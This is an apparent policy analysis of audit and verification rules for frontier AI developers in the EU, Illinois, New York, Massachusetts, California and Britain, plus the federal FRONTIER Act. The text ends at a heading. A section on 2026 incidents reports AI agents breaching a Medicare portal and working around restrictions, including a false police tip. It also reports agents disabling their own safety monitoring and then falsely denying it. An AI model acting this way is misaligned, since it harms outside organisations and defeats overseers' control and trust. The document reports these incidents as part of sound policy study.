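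The Act's critics have a stronger case when they call it vague. CSET regards the Code as the clearest account so far of what the EU expects from frontier developers, but its key terms are open to interpretation. Signatories must keep their frameworks "state of the art" and reduce risks to an "acceptable" level. They could follow the Code carefully and still learn later that the Commission doesn't think they complied. Exact rules would be easier to follow but would become outdated quickly, as tests of biological knowledge already have. Developers can ask the AI Office what it expects before a dispute begins, but that helps a company such as Google, which has lawyers in Brussels, more than it helps a new entrant.

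Europeans might also get new products later, or never. Meta said in 2024 that it would withhold its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU because European regulation was unpredictable. Apple delayed its AI features in the EU the same year. But Meta's dispute was largely about using personal data for training, and Apple blamed the EU's competition rules for large digital platforms. These cases show that companies will hold products back from Europe, but not that they do so because of the AI Act's safety duties. American policy can also keep products from Europeans. According to CSIS, the US government barred people who were not US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June 2026.

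Europe's dependence on American AI could also make the AI Office reluctant to use its strongest power, which is to withdraw a model. If it withdrew a leading one, European hospitals, banks and software companies that had built products on it would have to find a replacement quickly. Large EU fines on American technology companies have already angered President Donald Trump, as McNeil notes. Article 93 lets the AI Office avoid much of this by accepting a developer's promise to add safeguards and making it legally binding, while the model stays available.

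## Illinois's yearly audits of developers' safety plans

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed S.B. 315 on 6 July 2026. From 1 January 2028, the largest frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have followed their own safety frameworks, and they must publish the result. Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers do this yearly review themselves.

The bill passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 in May, with sponsors from both parties, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Its Senate sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, wanted safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs", according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. NYU Stern reports that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill, but three technology trade groups (NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association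 and the Chamber of Progress) opposed it, calling the audit premature because AI safety had no certified auditors, auditing methods or established standards. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Trump administration also strongly opposed state laws that regulate AI developers.

### Who needs an audit, and who can do it

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes its thresholds from the laws in California and New York: more than 10^26 training operations and more than $500 million in yearly revenue, including affiliates. Later fine-tuning counts toward the total operations, so a company can't avoid the law by splitting its training into stages. A company that crosses the thresholds after the law takes effect has 90 days before the duty applies.

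These companies must also register with the state's emergency management agency every year and share the cost of running the scheme. The agency publishes a list of registered companies, so outsiders can look up which developers should have published an audit. They could not do this for employers under New York City's hiring law.

The developer chooses its own auditor. The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on its findings. But the state doesn't approve auditors. The Act also doesn't require developers to change auditors periodically, or bar an auditor's staff from taking jobs at the developer.

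The rule on fees would prevent Larkfield, the invented developer, from paying a bonus for a clean report, but Larkfield could still change auditors after a harsh report. Plants in Gujarat had the same freedom under the old system, and their auditors routinely reported illegal pollution as legal. An auditor of frontier developers would have even more reason to please its clients because there are so few of these developers. The Act also doesn't define a "financial interest". Shares would clearly count, but it is less clear whether a consulting contract would. Arthur Andersen earned more from consulting for Enron than from auditing it.

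### What the auditor sees and what the state receives

Auditors get access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. The developer can make them read the material on its premises, limit their note-taking and forbid them from copying or removing anything.

Some of these limits are sensible, since an auditor's laptop could be an easy target for spies. But an auditor can't compare hundreds of test logs with release dates from memory. The Act doesn't specify what happens if the restrictions make the audit impractical, and it doesn't mention staff interviews or access to the models. An auditor could argue that the audit requires both, but a reluctant developer could reply that "material" doesn't include employees.

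The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have real authority. The lead auditor must sign the report, which must describe the auditor's methods, the information reviewed and any conflicts of interest, so readers should be able to tell a thorough audit from a superficial one.

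The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it, and send the redacted copy to the agency and the attorney general. It may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but it must describe and justify the redactions. The Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

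Officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still redact it on the same grounds. The Act therefore gives them no clear right to read the full audit. Another clause exempts unredacted reports that officials hold from freedom of information requests, so legislators evidently expected the state to obtain some. A company might volunteer one, or the attorney general might get one through a lawsuit. But the attorney general may not know there are grounds to sue if the evidence is in the redacted part.

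The auditor can check the developer's redactions in documents other than the audit report, because the audit covers the section of the Act that contains the redaction rules. The developer redacts the report itself after the audit is over, so the auditor can't check those redactions in the same way. The next year's auditor could object, but by then the information would be a year old.

### Compliance with a weak plan

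The text of the Act limits the audit to compliance with Section 10. That section covers the developer's framework, the reports it publishes with new models, its summaries of risks from internal use, and the truthfulness of its statements about catastrophic risk. The audit doesn't cover the duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers, which are in other sections. Levi and colleagues describe it more broadly, as an audit of compliance with the Act's obligations. Legislators may have intended a broader audit, since a clause on equivalent federal rules refers to audits of incident reporting.

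Critics' more basic objection is that a developer can pass the audit with a bad plan. The developer must explain its approach to ten subjects, including tests for dangerous capabilities, safeguards and the security of model weights, but it decides what to promise on each one. Larkfield could therefore pass by testing its model with a quiz of fifty textbook biology questions, and readers might mistake the clean report for proof that the model was safe.

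Larkfield could also change its plan. The Act gives it 30 days to publish and explain a material change, so it might drop the biology test, release a model the next day and tell the public nearly a month later. The auditor would check whether Larkfield published the change on time but would not judge whether the change was wise.

Like California's law, the Act may discourage good plans, because a precise promise is easier to break. An auditor could never catch a company breaking a typical vague commitment such as "we may also solicit external expert input", which NYU Stern quotes from an existing framework.

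One part of the audit comes close to judging adequacy. Section 10 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If Larkfield announced that its tests had ruled out any help with biological weapons, the auditor could ask whether fifty textbook questions support that claim. Larkfield would have a defence if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith, but following its plan would not be a defence. It could avoid the problem by claiming less, which would at least give the public a more accurate picture.

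### Auditing standards that barely exist

Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In financial auditing, this phrase refers to detailed published rules for planning an audit, gathering evidence and reporting the results. Frontier AI has no equivalent rules, as the trade groups complained.

The gap matters less for a compliance audit than it would for an adequacy assessment, because comparing test logs with release dates is ordinary work for an auditor.

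Deciding which failures are serious enough to report is harder. Larkfield finished testing its fourth model nine days after releasing it. One auditor might conclude that Larkfield substantially complied because the late test found nothing alarming, while another might call the delay a material deviation because the model was Larkfield's most capable. Financial auditors have conventions for deciding when an error is large enough to mislead investors, but AI auditors have none for safety tests. Until they do, an auditor who wants to keep a client can choose the lenient reading without doing anything obviously wrong.

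Qualified auditors will also be difficult to find. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) warns that traditional auditors may know too little about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or the independence the Act requires. The law firm suggests that cybersecurity auditors could learn what they need by 2028. The Act's wording on competence also allows an audit firm to contract with safety researchers. Illinois has not made its agency responsible for writing audit standards, but NYU Stern suggests that the agency could publish non-binding guidance on what an adequate audit involves.

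### What the fines would deter

Only the attorney general can sue for a violation. The maximum fine is $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company just above the revenue threshold, these fines equal 0.2% and 0.6% of annual revenue. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, they equal 0.005% and 0.015%, far below the European maximum of 3%.

Even so, the fines may be large enough to make companies get an audit, because a limited audit would probably cost less than the maximum fine. Companies also have little to gain from openly defying a law when the state publishes a list of the companies it covers.

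The fines are much less likely to make a company keep an expensive promise. Suppose Larkfield's fourth model brings in an extra $1 million a day. Releasing it nine days before its test finishes would earn Larkfield an extra $9 million and risk a $1 million fine. Even the higher fine for a repeat violation would leave the company $6 million better off.

An unfavorable audit could cost Larkfield more than the fine if customers or investors read it. The Act doesn't let victims sue for a violation, but it preserves their rights under other laws. An auditor's finding that Larkfield ignored its own plan could help them prove negligence. Both effects depend on the finding not being redacted.

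### The case for starting with compliance

NYU Stern defends the Illinois law as a modest first step. Experts generally agree that measures of AI safety are still contested, so an auditor judging a plan's adequacy today would often be enforcing a personal opinion. CDT likewise finds little agreement on which risks matter most and how they might arise. A compliance audit avoids these disputes because the company has already chosen the test. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) similarly calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

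The delay before the first audits could also help the auditing profession grow. Auditors have almost eighteen months from the governor's signature to prepare, and NYU Stern expects the law to encourage better standards and methods across the country.

Separating the two questions also makes sense because anyone can read and criticise a published framework, but only someone with access to the company's records can find out whether the company follows it. Illinois has auditors check compliance, which outsiders are least able to check on their own, as the dispute in California over OpenAI's missing risk tiers showed.

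But outsiders can't fully judge a plan's quality from its published text. METR learned partly from private correspondence with Anthropic that the company's staff survey was weak. A compliance auditor might see similar evidence but have no duty to report it if the company had promised only to do a survey.

Starting with compliance makes sense while there is no agreed standard for an adequate safety plan, but audits should eventually assess adequacy too. From 2029 the agency must publish a yearly report that can recommend changes to the Act, and by then it may have some audits to learn from.

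### Whether the 2026 agent incidents would have counted

In 2026, AI agents repeatedly acted on other organisations' systems in ways the agents' developers had not intended. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the Australian government didn't hear about the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

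In October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes how its Claude models acted on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

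Illinois's incident-reporting rules don't start until January 2027, so they applied to none of these cases. If they had been in force, the companies would have had to report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it met any of the Act's four grounds for a "critical safety incident".

| Ground | Medicare breach | Anthropic's cases |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or steals model weights without permission, causing death or injury | No | No |
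| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | No, the direct effects were minor | No, the impact was minimal |
| A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury | No reported injury | No reported injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, showing a materially higher catastrophic risk | Only if the agent also deceived OpenAI in this way | Only if a model also deceived Anthropic in this way |

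Probably neither company would have had to report. The second ground doesn't mention injury, but the Act defines catastrophic risk in terms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Only the fourth ground could cover a harmless warning sign, and it applies only when a model deceives its own developer. Claude's false tip could have misled the police, but that is different from deceiving Anthropic. Haiku is also one of Anthropic's smaller models, so it may not have been trained with enough compute to count as a frontier model.

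A later disclosure from OpenAI comes closer. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases where agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. That looks like a model deceiving its developer about its controls. But OpenAI could argue that the lie came after the agent had weakened the monitoring, or that neither case showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It said the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, though it had no satisfying explanation. OpenAI would judge the cases first, and the state could disagree only if it learned of them some other way.

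The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, defines an incident more broadly than the Illinois Act does. Even a broader definition in the Illinois Act might not have helped Australia. Developers send their reports to Illinois officials, and the Act lets those officials pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. It doesn't mention foreign governments or the organisations whose systems a model has attacked.

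### What a yearly audit could have caught

If the audit requirement had already applied in 2026, and OpenAI's auditor had worked from January to March and reported in April, the audit could only have revealed weaknesses that made the Medicare breach in June more likely. A developer must cover in its framework the risk that models it uses internally will get around its oversight. If OpenAI had promised to monitor its agents' internet activity and wasn't doing so, the auditor could have reported this two months before the breach, but without such a promise there would have been no deviation to report.

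The next audit, in April 2027, might have uncovered the breach itself, but ten months late and about seven months after the Australian government learned of it. An auditor working in the autumn would have been faster, but no faster than OpenAI, which disclosed the breach in September. Yearly audits are too slow to give early warning. The Act also requires developers to send summaries of their assessments of internal risks to the state, normally every three months, but these describe risks in general and wouldn't necessarily mention an incident.

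Audits are better suited to checking whether the company's own monitoring works. The framework has to explain how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. An auditor could sample agent activity, check whether the company's monitors flagged the suspicious cases, and measure how long it took someone to read the alerts. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). An auditor who found a backlog of unread alerts in April might have prevented some of those cases or shortened the delays.

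Companies may also find problems when they prepare for an audit. While gathering records for METR, Anthropic discovered a break-in it had missed, and a yearly audit would give every large developer a reason to look for such incidents. But a company that discovered another Medicare breach could still decide that it fell outside the definition of a reportable incident and keep it private, and it is unclear whether the auditor's job includes checking that decision.

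### New York's bill for accredited verifiers

New York may restore the audit requirement that it dropped from its own disclosure law, the RAISE Act. NYU Stern says the state removed the requirement after passing it, but according to MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill*, it was already gone when the act was awaiting the governor's decision in June 2025.

New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026) would require large developers to hire a "third party verifier" every year. Like the Illinois auditor, the verifier would check whether the developer followed its own framework. But the bill would fix several weaknesses in the Illinois law:

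- The verifier would have to point out where the framework is too vague to check, so a promise to act "as appropriate" would at least attract criticism.
- It would examine the developer's redactions, and whether its public statements matched what the verifier had found.
- The verifier, not the developer, would publish the summary of the report.
- State officials could inspect the unredacted report.

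From 2029, developers could hire only state-accredited verifiers. The state would have until July 2028 to write the rules, which would set the access verifiers need and let officials revoke a bad verifier's accreditation. The rules could also stop a verifier's employees from going straight to work for a frontier developer. Officials would review the rules every year. Verifiers would then answer to a regulator as well as a client, although the client would still choose and pay them.

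The New York bill would not require verifiers to judge whether a plan was good enough, and it would keep the same maximum fines as in Illinois. The Senate referred it to a committee in May, and FastDemocracy's *S 10373* (2026) lists no votes. An identical bill, New York State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026), went to a committee in late July. New York's two-year legislative session ends in December, so supporters will probably have to reintroduce the proposal in 2027.

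### Massachusetts and independent testing

The Massachusetts Senate went further in July, when it passed an economic development bill that would make large developers hire outsiders to assess the danger of their models at least every 120 days. Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, explains that these evaluators would judge the catastrophic risks for themselves, whatever the developer's guidelines said. A separate yearly review would check compliance, as in Illinois. The developer would have to publish the evaluators' findings, but the state could not use them to halt AI development.

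An amendment in the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* gives more detail. Evaluators would consider each type of catastrophic risk, taking into account what the models can do, how someone might misuse them and how good the safeguards are. They would also assess whether the models could automate AI research. Larkfield could not pass this kind of evaluation just by running the textbook quiz its plan promised.

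The Massachusetts proposal has divided the companies that supported the Illinois law. Anthropic calls the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country", while OpenAI wants states to follow Illinois. Google also disagrees with Anthropic, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. Donnie Fowler, who leads OpenAI's work on state policy, told Ryan that an Illinois audit is like a yearly car inspection that checks the brake lights and windscreen wipers. He compared the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and rebuilding it every few months. The inspection comparison makes the Illinois audit sound stricter than it is, because the auditor applies the developer's own standard rather than one set by the state, as a car inspector would.

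Fowler is right that the evaluations would take much more work. METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks and covered one question. If evaluators put the same effort into each of four areas (weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research), each evaluation would take about 108 person-weeks. Three evaluations a year would require seven or eight full-time people per developer. Existing assessors could probably manage this for a handful of companies, but they would have less time for other work.

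OpenAI also warns that the reviews would delay cybersecurity models that could protect people from the risks legislators fear. The amendment makes such delays less likely because it gives a developer up to 30 days after publishing a risk report to engage an evaluator, so the evaluation isn't a condition of release. A company might still hold back a model for fear of a bad result, but supporters would count some of those delays as a benefit.

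The provision may not become law. The House passed its version of the economic development bill by 148 votes to 2 without any rules on frontier AI, and six legislators have been trying to reconcile the two versions since 30 July. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, reports that they were still negotiating in early December. One of the six, the chair of the House budget committee, said lawmakers might not finish all twelve bills at this stage. Governor Maura Healey, who did not include the AI rules in her original proposal, would also have to accept them. The bill will lapse if the two chambers don't agree on a final text by 5 January 2027.

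## California's scheme for approving AI auditors

On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two California laws, A.B. 1405 and S.B. 813, that set up a system for registering and recognising AI auditors but do not require any developer to hire one. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that he also called on the federal government to pass national rules. Illinois, by contrast, will require frontier developers to hire auditors from 2028 but has no procedure for approving the auditors.

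### Why a mandate needs qualified auditors

A law that requires audits achieves little if anyone can call themselves an auditor. Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, wants an easy audit in Illinois. It could hire a small firm that has a few safety researchers on contract and usually finds nothing wrong. Larkfield would be the first to judge the firm's competence, and the state might not check it until a problem occurred.

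Trade groups made a similar argument in their letter against A.B. 1405, where they also complained about the shortage of AI auditors. They wrote that an auditor's professional standing may matter even more than being a third party. They wanted auditors to be certified, face penalties for misconduct, keep trade secrets confidential, and follow standards clear enough for courts and shareholders to rely on. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection concluded from the letter that the main obstacle to compulsory audits was the lack of such a framework, not a lack of interest. A.B. 1405 was meant to supply part of that framework.

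### What each law does

| | A.B. 1405 | S.B. 813 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Anyone who audits the controls a company needs to comply with state law | Auditors with expertise in assessing the risks of AI |
| Must auditors take part? | Yes, if they offer such audits | No |
| Must AI companies hire one? | No | No |
| What officials examine first | Information the auditor supplies about itself | Qualifications, methods and independence |
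| Start | Unregistered audits become illegal on 1 January 2029 | Criteria are due by 1 January 2028, with no date for the first approvals |

The first law, set out in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public register run by the state's Government Operations Agency. Auditors must list the standards they use and explain any claims they make about the accuracy of their methods. Their reports must cover the results, possible remedies, and whether the company followed its own safety rules, and must disclose anything in scope that the auditor did not assess and any important gaps in access. These disclosures should make it harder for a company to present a narrow audit as a thorough one, though the report goes to the company, which doesn't have to publish anything.

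The law also bars auditors from auditing their own work, and anyone who held a relevant job at the company in the past 12 months can't join the audit. An earlier version would also have barred auditors from taking a job at the company for 12 months afterwards. The final version bars them only while they are working on the audit, so they can take a job there as soon as it ends.

The law treats licensed accountants as meeting its requirements on reports and independence if they follow their own profession's rules, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints about them. This gives the new field some experienced professionals who can lose their licences, as the trade groups wanted. But accounting rules were not written for judging whether a biology test is sound.

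The law doesn't require the agency to assess auditors' competence before registering them, though the agency can investigate complaints and remove bad auditors. The register covers only audits of compliance with state law, so groups like METR could probably keep testing models by private agreement without joining it.

S.B. 813 is more selective. Under its final text, the agency can designate an auditor as an independent verification organization (IVO) if the auditor has shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI. Applicants must submit the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical staff and is independent of the companies it assesses. Those companies may still pay it a market fee, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. An IVO must report every year on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding.

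The version that the committee analysed in July went further. A seven-member commission would have written two kinds of standard, one for compliance with the law and an "advanced safety standard" for companies that wanted to exceed it. The advanced standard would have been a test of whether a system's risk was appropriate given its purpose and the harm it might cause. In late August, days before the final votes, legislators removed the commission and both kinds of standard. The Assembly then passed the bill by 67 votes to 6 and the Senate agreed with no votes against, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). An IVO can still do an adequacy assessment, but it will judge a developer by criteria that the IVO itself proposed.

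### Regulatory markets

The idea behind IVOs goes back to Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, they proposed that governments set the outcome they want and license private companies as regulators. Each AI company would have to buy regulation from a licensed regulator of its choice. The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper ways of achieving the outcome, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that failed.

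For example, a government might allow self-driving cars no more than two serious crashes per 10 million miles. One private regulator might rely on simulations and another on sensors in every car. Officials would not need to know which method was better, because they could count the crashes. The private regulators could also pay industry salaries and change their methods without waiting for a legislature.

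California has adopted only part of this. IVOs can compete on method, but the state sets no outcome for them to achieve and no company has to use them. The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, supported the July version and described it as a system in which the state would set public-interest outcomes and independent experts would verify them, but that description no longer fits the law.

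### The race to the laxest verifier

Competition between verifiers could favor lenient ones. Suppose Larkfield can choose between a verifier that takes ten weeks, charges $1 million and often finds problems, and another that takes two weeks, charges $300,000 and rarely finds any. If customers treat the two approvals as equal, Larkfield has a strong incentive to choose the second. The stricter verifier then has to relax its tests or lose business.

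In Hadfield and Clark's scheme, the government prevents this by checking results. That works for car crashes but not for rare catastrophes. Suppose a lax verifier has five clients, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. The chance that none of them would cause one in ten years is 95%. If a strict verifier cut each client's risk to 1 in 10,000, that chance would be 99.5%, so officials could not tell the two verifiers apart by counting catastrophes.

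They would have to examine the verifiers' work instead. They could repeat a sample of audits, as Brundage and colleagues suggest, or plant a fault in a model and see which verifiers find it, as researchers already do in auditing games. They could also stop a company from changing verifiers right after a bad report, or at least make it disclose the change.

S.B. 813 contains weaker safeguards. The agency must write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO, taking into account poor work, false statements, conflicts of interest, missing records and lapses in cybersecurity. But the law doesn't require officials to repeat any audits, and it doesn't restrict companies from shopping around among IVOs. It relies on someone noticing that an IVO is lax, and New York City's experience with hiring software suggests that this may not happen.

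The race is also fiercer when an approval is very valuable to developers, as it would have been under early versions of the bill.

### What a verified company gets in court

In March 2025, Senator Jerry McNerney amended S.B. 813 to have the attorney general designate private bodies that would certify AI models. Certification would have protected developers against lawsuits over injuries and property damage.

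Suppose criminals use Larkfield's certified model to shut down a hospital's computers, and an injured patient sues Larkfield. Under the March 2025 version, certification would have been an affirmative defence, so Larkfield could have defeated the claim by showing that the model was certified when the injury happened. An amendment in May weakened this to a rebuttable presumption that Larkfield had taken reasonable care, so the patient could have won by proving that it hadn't. People who sue for negligence usually have to prove carelessness anyway, so the presumption would have helped Larkfield much less than the original defence.

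Legislators removed the presumption in January 2026. Under the final law, an audit that follows a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. Larkfield could show the jury its audit, and the patient could argue that the auditor used a weak test. The law also doesn't make a company liable just for failing to meet one of the standards.

The case for stronger protection is that companies need a reason to join a voluntary scheme. An audit costs money and may create a document that helps someone sue. Without a legal benefit, a company may decide it is better off not knowing about its problems, as some employers in New York seem to have done. Legal protection would also reward careful companies, which a jury might otherwise punish for an accident nobody could have foreseen.

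The case against giving certified developers legal protection is that victims would have borne the consequences of a private body's mistakes. Nobody can yet reliably certify that a frontier model is safe, and developers would have paid for the certificates that protected them. Legal protection would also have given developers a much stronger incentive to seek out the laxest verifier, because even a superficial certificate could have saved a company millions of dollars.

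The final rule is the better one while tests are this unreliable, but it leaves IVOs with an uncertain market, because developers may see little reason to pay for audits until California or their business customers require them. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told CIO Dive that audits could increase trust between AI developers and the businesses that use their products. She sees the laws as a first step towards a system with "more required or expected audits".

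### Too few experts, and rules made outside the usual process

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the July version unless legislators amended it. It argued that seven people couldn't know enough to set standards for medicine, finance, transport, cybersecurity and every other use of AI. Only one seat was for an academic who had studied AI safety. The others were for two businesses, civil society, workers, the accountancy board and the attorney general. The Chamber preferred established standards organisations, which bring together thousands of specialists over many years.

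Those years are a serious drawback, as the delay to the EU's high-risk rules showed. But the Chamber was right that the commission lacked expertise. The committee suggested adding staff or having specialist working groups draft the standards.

The final law keeps the working groups but drops the commission. The groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers will know how the models work, and competitors may be less likely to agree on rules that favour one of them. But frontier developers share an interest in easy audits, so the groups could still recommend criteria that suit the companies being audited. The agency will need enough expertise of its own to recognise such criteria.

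The Chamber also feared that supposedly voluntary standards would become binding in practice. It complained that the bill did not specify whether they would go through California's usual rulemaking process, in which an agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments and can be challenged in court. The committee suggested using that process. S.B. 813 doesn't mention it, but a court might require it anyway, because state agencies normally have to follow it unless a law exempts them, and the bill contains no exemption. A.B. 1405 does mention the process, for any regulations the agency adopts about registered auditors.

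Supporters can reply that a formal process is less necessary when no company has to use an IVO. This is a good answer for now, but it would be weaker if juries treated a missing audit as a sign of carelessness, or if a later law made the audits compulsory. The agency could avoid most of the problem by taking public comments on its criteria whether or not it has to.

### A patchwork of state schemes

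Ohio and Connecticut have pursued their own verification schemes, and Illinois, New York and Massachusetts have laws or bills with different requirements for outside reviewers. Opponents fear that developers will face inconsistent rules from state to state. An auditor approved in California might not qualify in Ohio, and Larkfield might have to explain the same bioweapons test to three teams, each using a different report format.

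A large developer could afford the extra fees, but wasting scarce experts would be a bigger problem. If three teams examined the same question, two of them could have been examining something else. Different rules could also let companies look for the state with the easiest approval, which would put states under the same pressure as verifiers to lower their standards.

To limit duplication, S.B. 813 requires the agency to align its criteria with existing professional standards where practicable, and to accept audits done under substantially similar requirements if they also satisfy California's. Other states could adopt similar rules, but California can't require them to. The objection also applies more to compulsory audits than to California's voluntary scheme, since Larkfield can avoid a second set of rules by not hiring an IVO.

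A patchwork of state rules has some benefits while nobody knows which approach works best. California can learn from the Illinois audits before it requires any of its own, and a mistake in one state doesn't have to bind the whole country. Developers mostly want a single national system. In a statement published by CIO Dive, OpenAI said it preferred federal assessments but called California's laws a step in the right direction. A bipartisan draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would use federally licensed verifiers and override state laws on AI model development for three years. As of early December, nobody had formally introduced it, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

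### Britain's slower approach

The UK government has also tried to turn AI auditing into a profession, but without a register or a deadline for approving anyone. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published in September 2025, covers assurance of AI in general, not just frontier models. The government favoured professional certification in the long run but thought the field first had to agree on what good work looked like. It planned to bring together experts and organisations to develop a voluntary code of ethics, a description of the skills auditors need, and guidance on what information they should be able to see. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

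The British approach avoids giving auditors an official title before anyone knows how to judge them. California risks doing so, because its agency must publish criteria by January 2028 whether or not the methods are ready. But under the British approach, nobody can stop a bad auditor from selling audits, and a voluntary code may attract mainly the firms that already behave well. A deadline also forces officials to settle questions that experts might otherwise debate for years.

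The two approaches could work together. California's agency must consider standards from other organisations, so it could use a British list of skills when deciding who qualifies as an IVO. But neither approach creates much demand for audits of frontier developers, because neither requires them.

### The ASSURE Act and evaluators inside the company

California may soon require much closer inspection. On 7 December 2026 Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who also wrote A.B. 1405, introduced the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act. Under the bill, the state would assign evaluators to work inside large frontier developers, defined as those that spend over $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. Because the threshold is based on spending instead of revenue, it would cover a company that trains powerful models but has not yet sold anything.

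Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) explains that the bill responds to gaps in S.B. 53, which may not have required developers to report any of the past year's incidents. Developers would have to report the kinds of loss of control seen recently within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. They would also have to assess a model for catastrophic risk both before using it internally and before releasing it. The state's emergency office could issue emergency orders, including orders to suspend a model's training or use.

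*RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the bill would also lower the compute threshold to 10^25 operations, the same as the EU's. Mowshowitz strongly supports the bill, although he expects legislators to fix some technical problems. He thinks it would put the leading developers at a disadvantage, contrary to the usual complaint that safety rules protect them from smaller rivals. The bill's heaviest duties fall on companies with large research budgets, but they would burden a challenger whose budget had just passed $100 million more than they would burden Google.

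Resident evaluators would solve some problems that yearly audits can't. A yearly auditor might discover months later that Larkfield had released its fourth model before the bioweapons test finished, but an evaluator on site could ask about the test before the release. She could also examine models that only employees use and notice when a safety team was under pressure to finish early. The METR researcher who fooled Anthropic's monitoring software needed weeks inside the company to find the weakness. Because the state would assign the evaluators, Larkfield couldn't replace one for being too strict.

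The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at nuclear power plants and limits how long they can stay at one plant, because inspectors who share an office with the same people for years may begin to see problems as the company sees them. Rotation would be harder in AI, since each new evaluator would have to learn how a fast-changing company works, and there are few people to choose from. If a dozen developers had four evaluators each, the state would need 48.

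Each evaluator would also be one more person who could leak a company's secrets or become a target for spies, so the state would have to vet and protect them. After an accident, a developer might argue in its defence that the state, through its evaluator, had seen the risk and not objected. The state could reduce this danger by making clear that an evaluator's presence doesn't mean approval.

The emergency powers could make an evaluator's daily work harder. Employees may speak less freely to someone whose report could lead the state to suspend their model, especially after OpenAI dismissed the researcher who had been METR's contact. The bill would strengthen whistleblower protections, but most of what an evaluator needs to know comes up in ordinary conversation, well before anyone considers reporting wrongdoing. The evaluator would also rely on the company's own monitoring to know much of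 what its agents do. If OpenAI missed the attack on Hugging Face, as California alleges, an evaluator working in its office that week might have missed it too.

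## The FRONTIER Act: federally licensed verifiers and a test of adequacy

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require the largest AI developers to hire federally licensed verifiers. California will recognise AI verifiers but won't require developers to hire them. Verifiers under the Act would judge whether a developer's safety plan is good enough, whereas auditors in Illinois will check only whether the developer follows its plan. The Act would set national rules and take away much of the states' power to regulate catastrophic risk.

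The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a draft that Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released on 4 June 2026. Besides frontier models, that draft covered workforce development, AI literacy and international standards, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Obernolte and Trahan revised the parts on frontier models over seven weeks in response to comments. They introduced the result as H.R. 9925 on 23 July, with two more sponsors from each party.

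### Two tiers of developer

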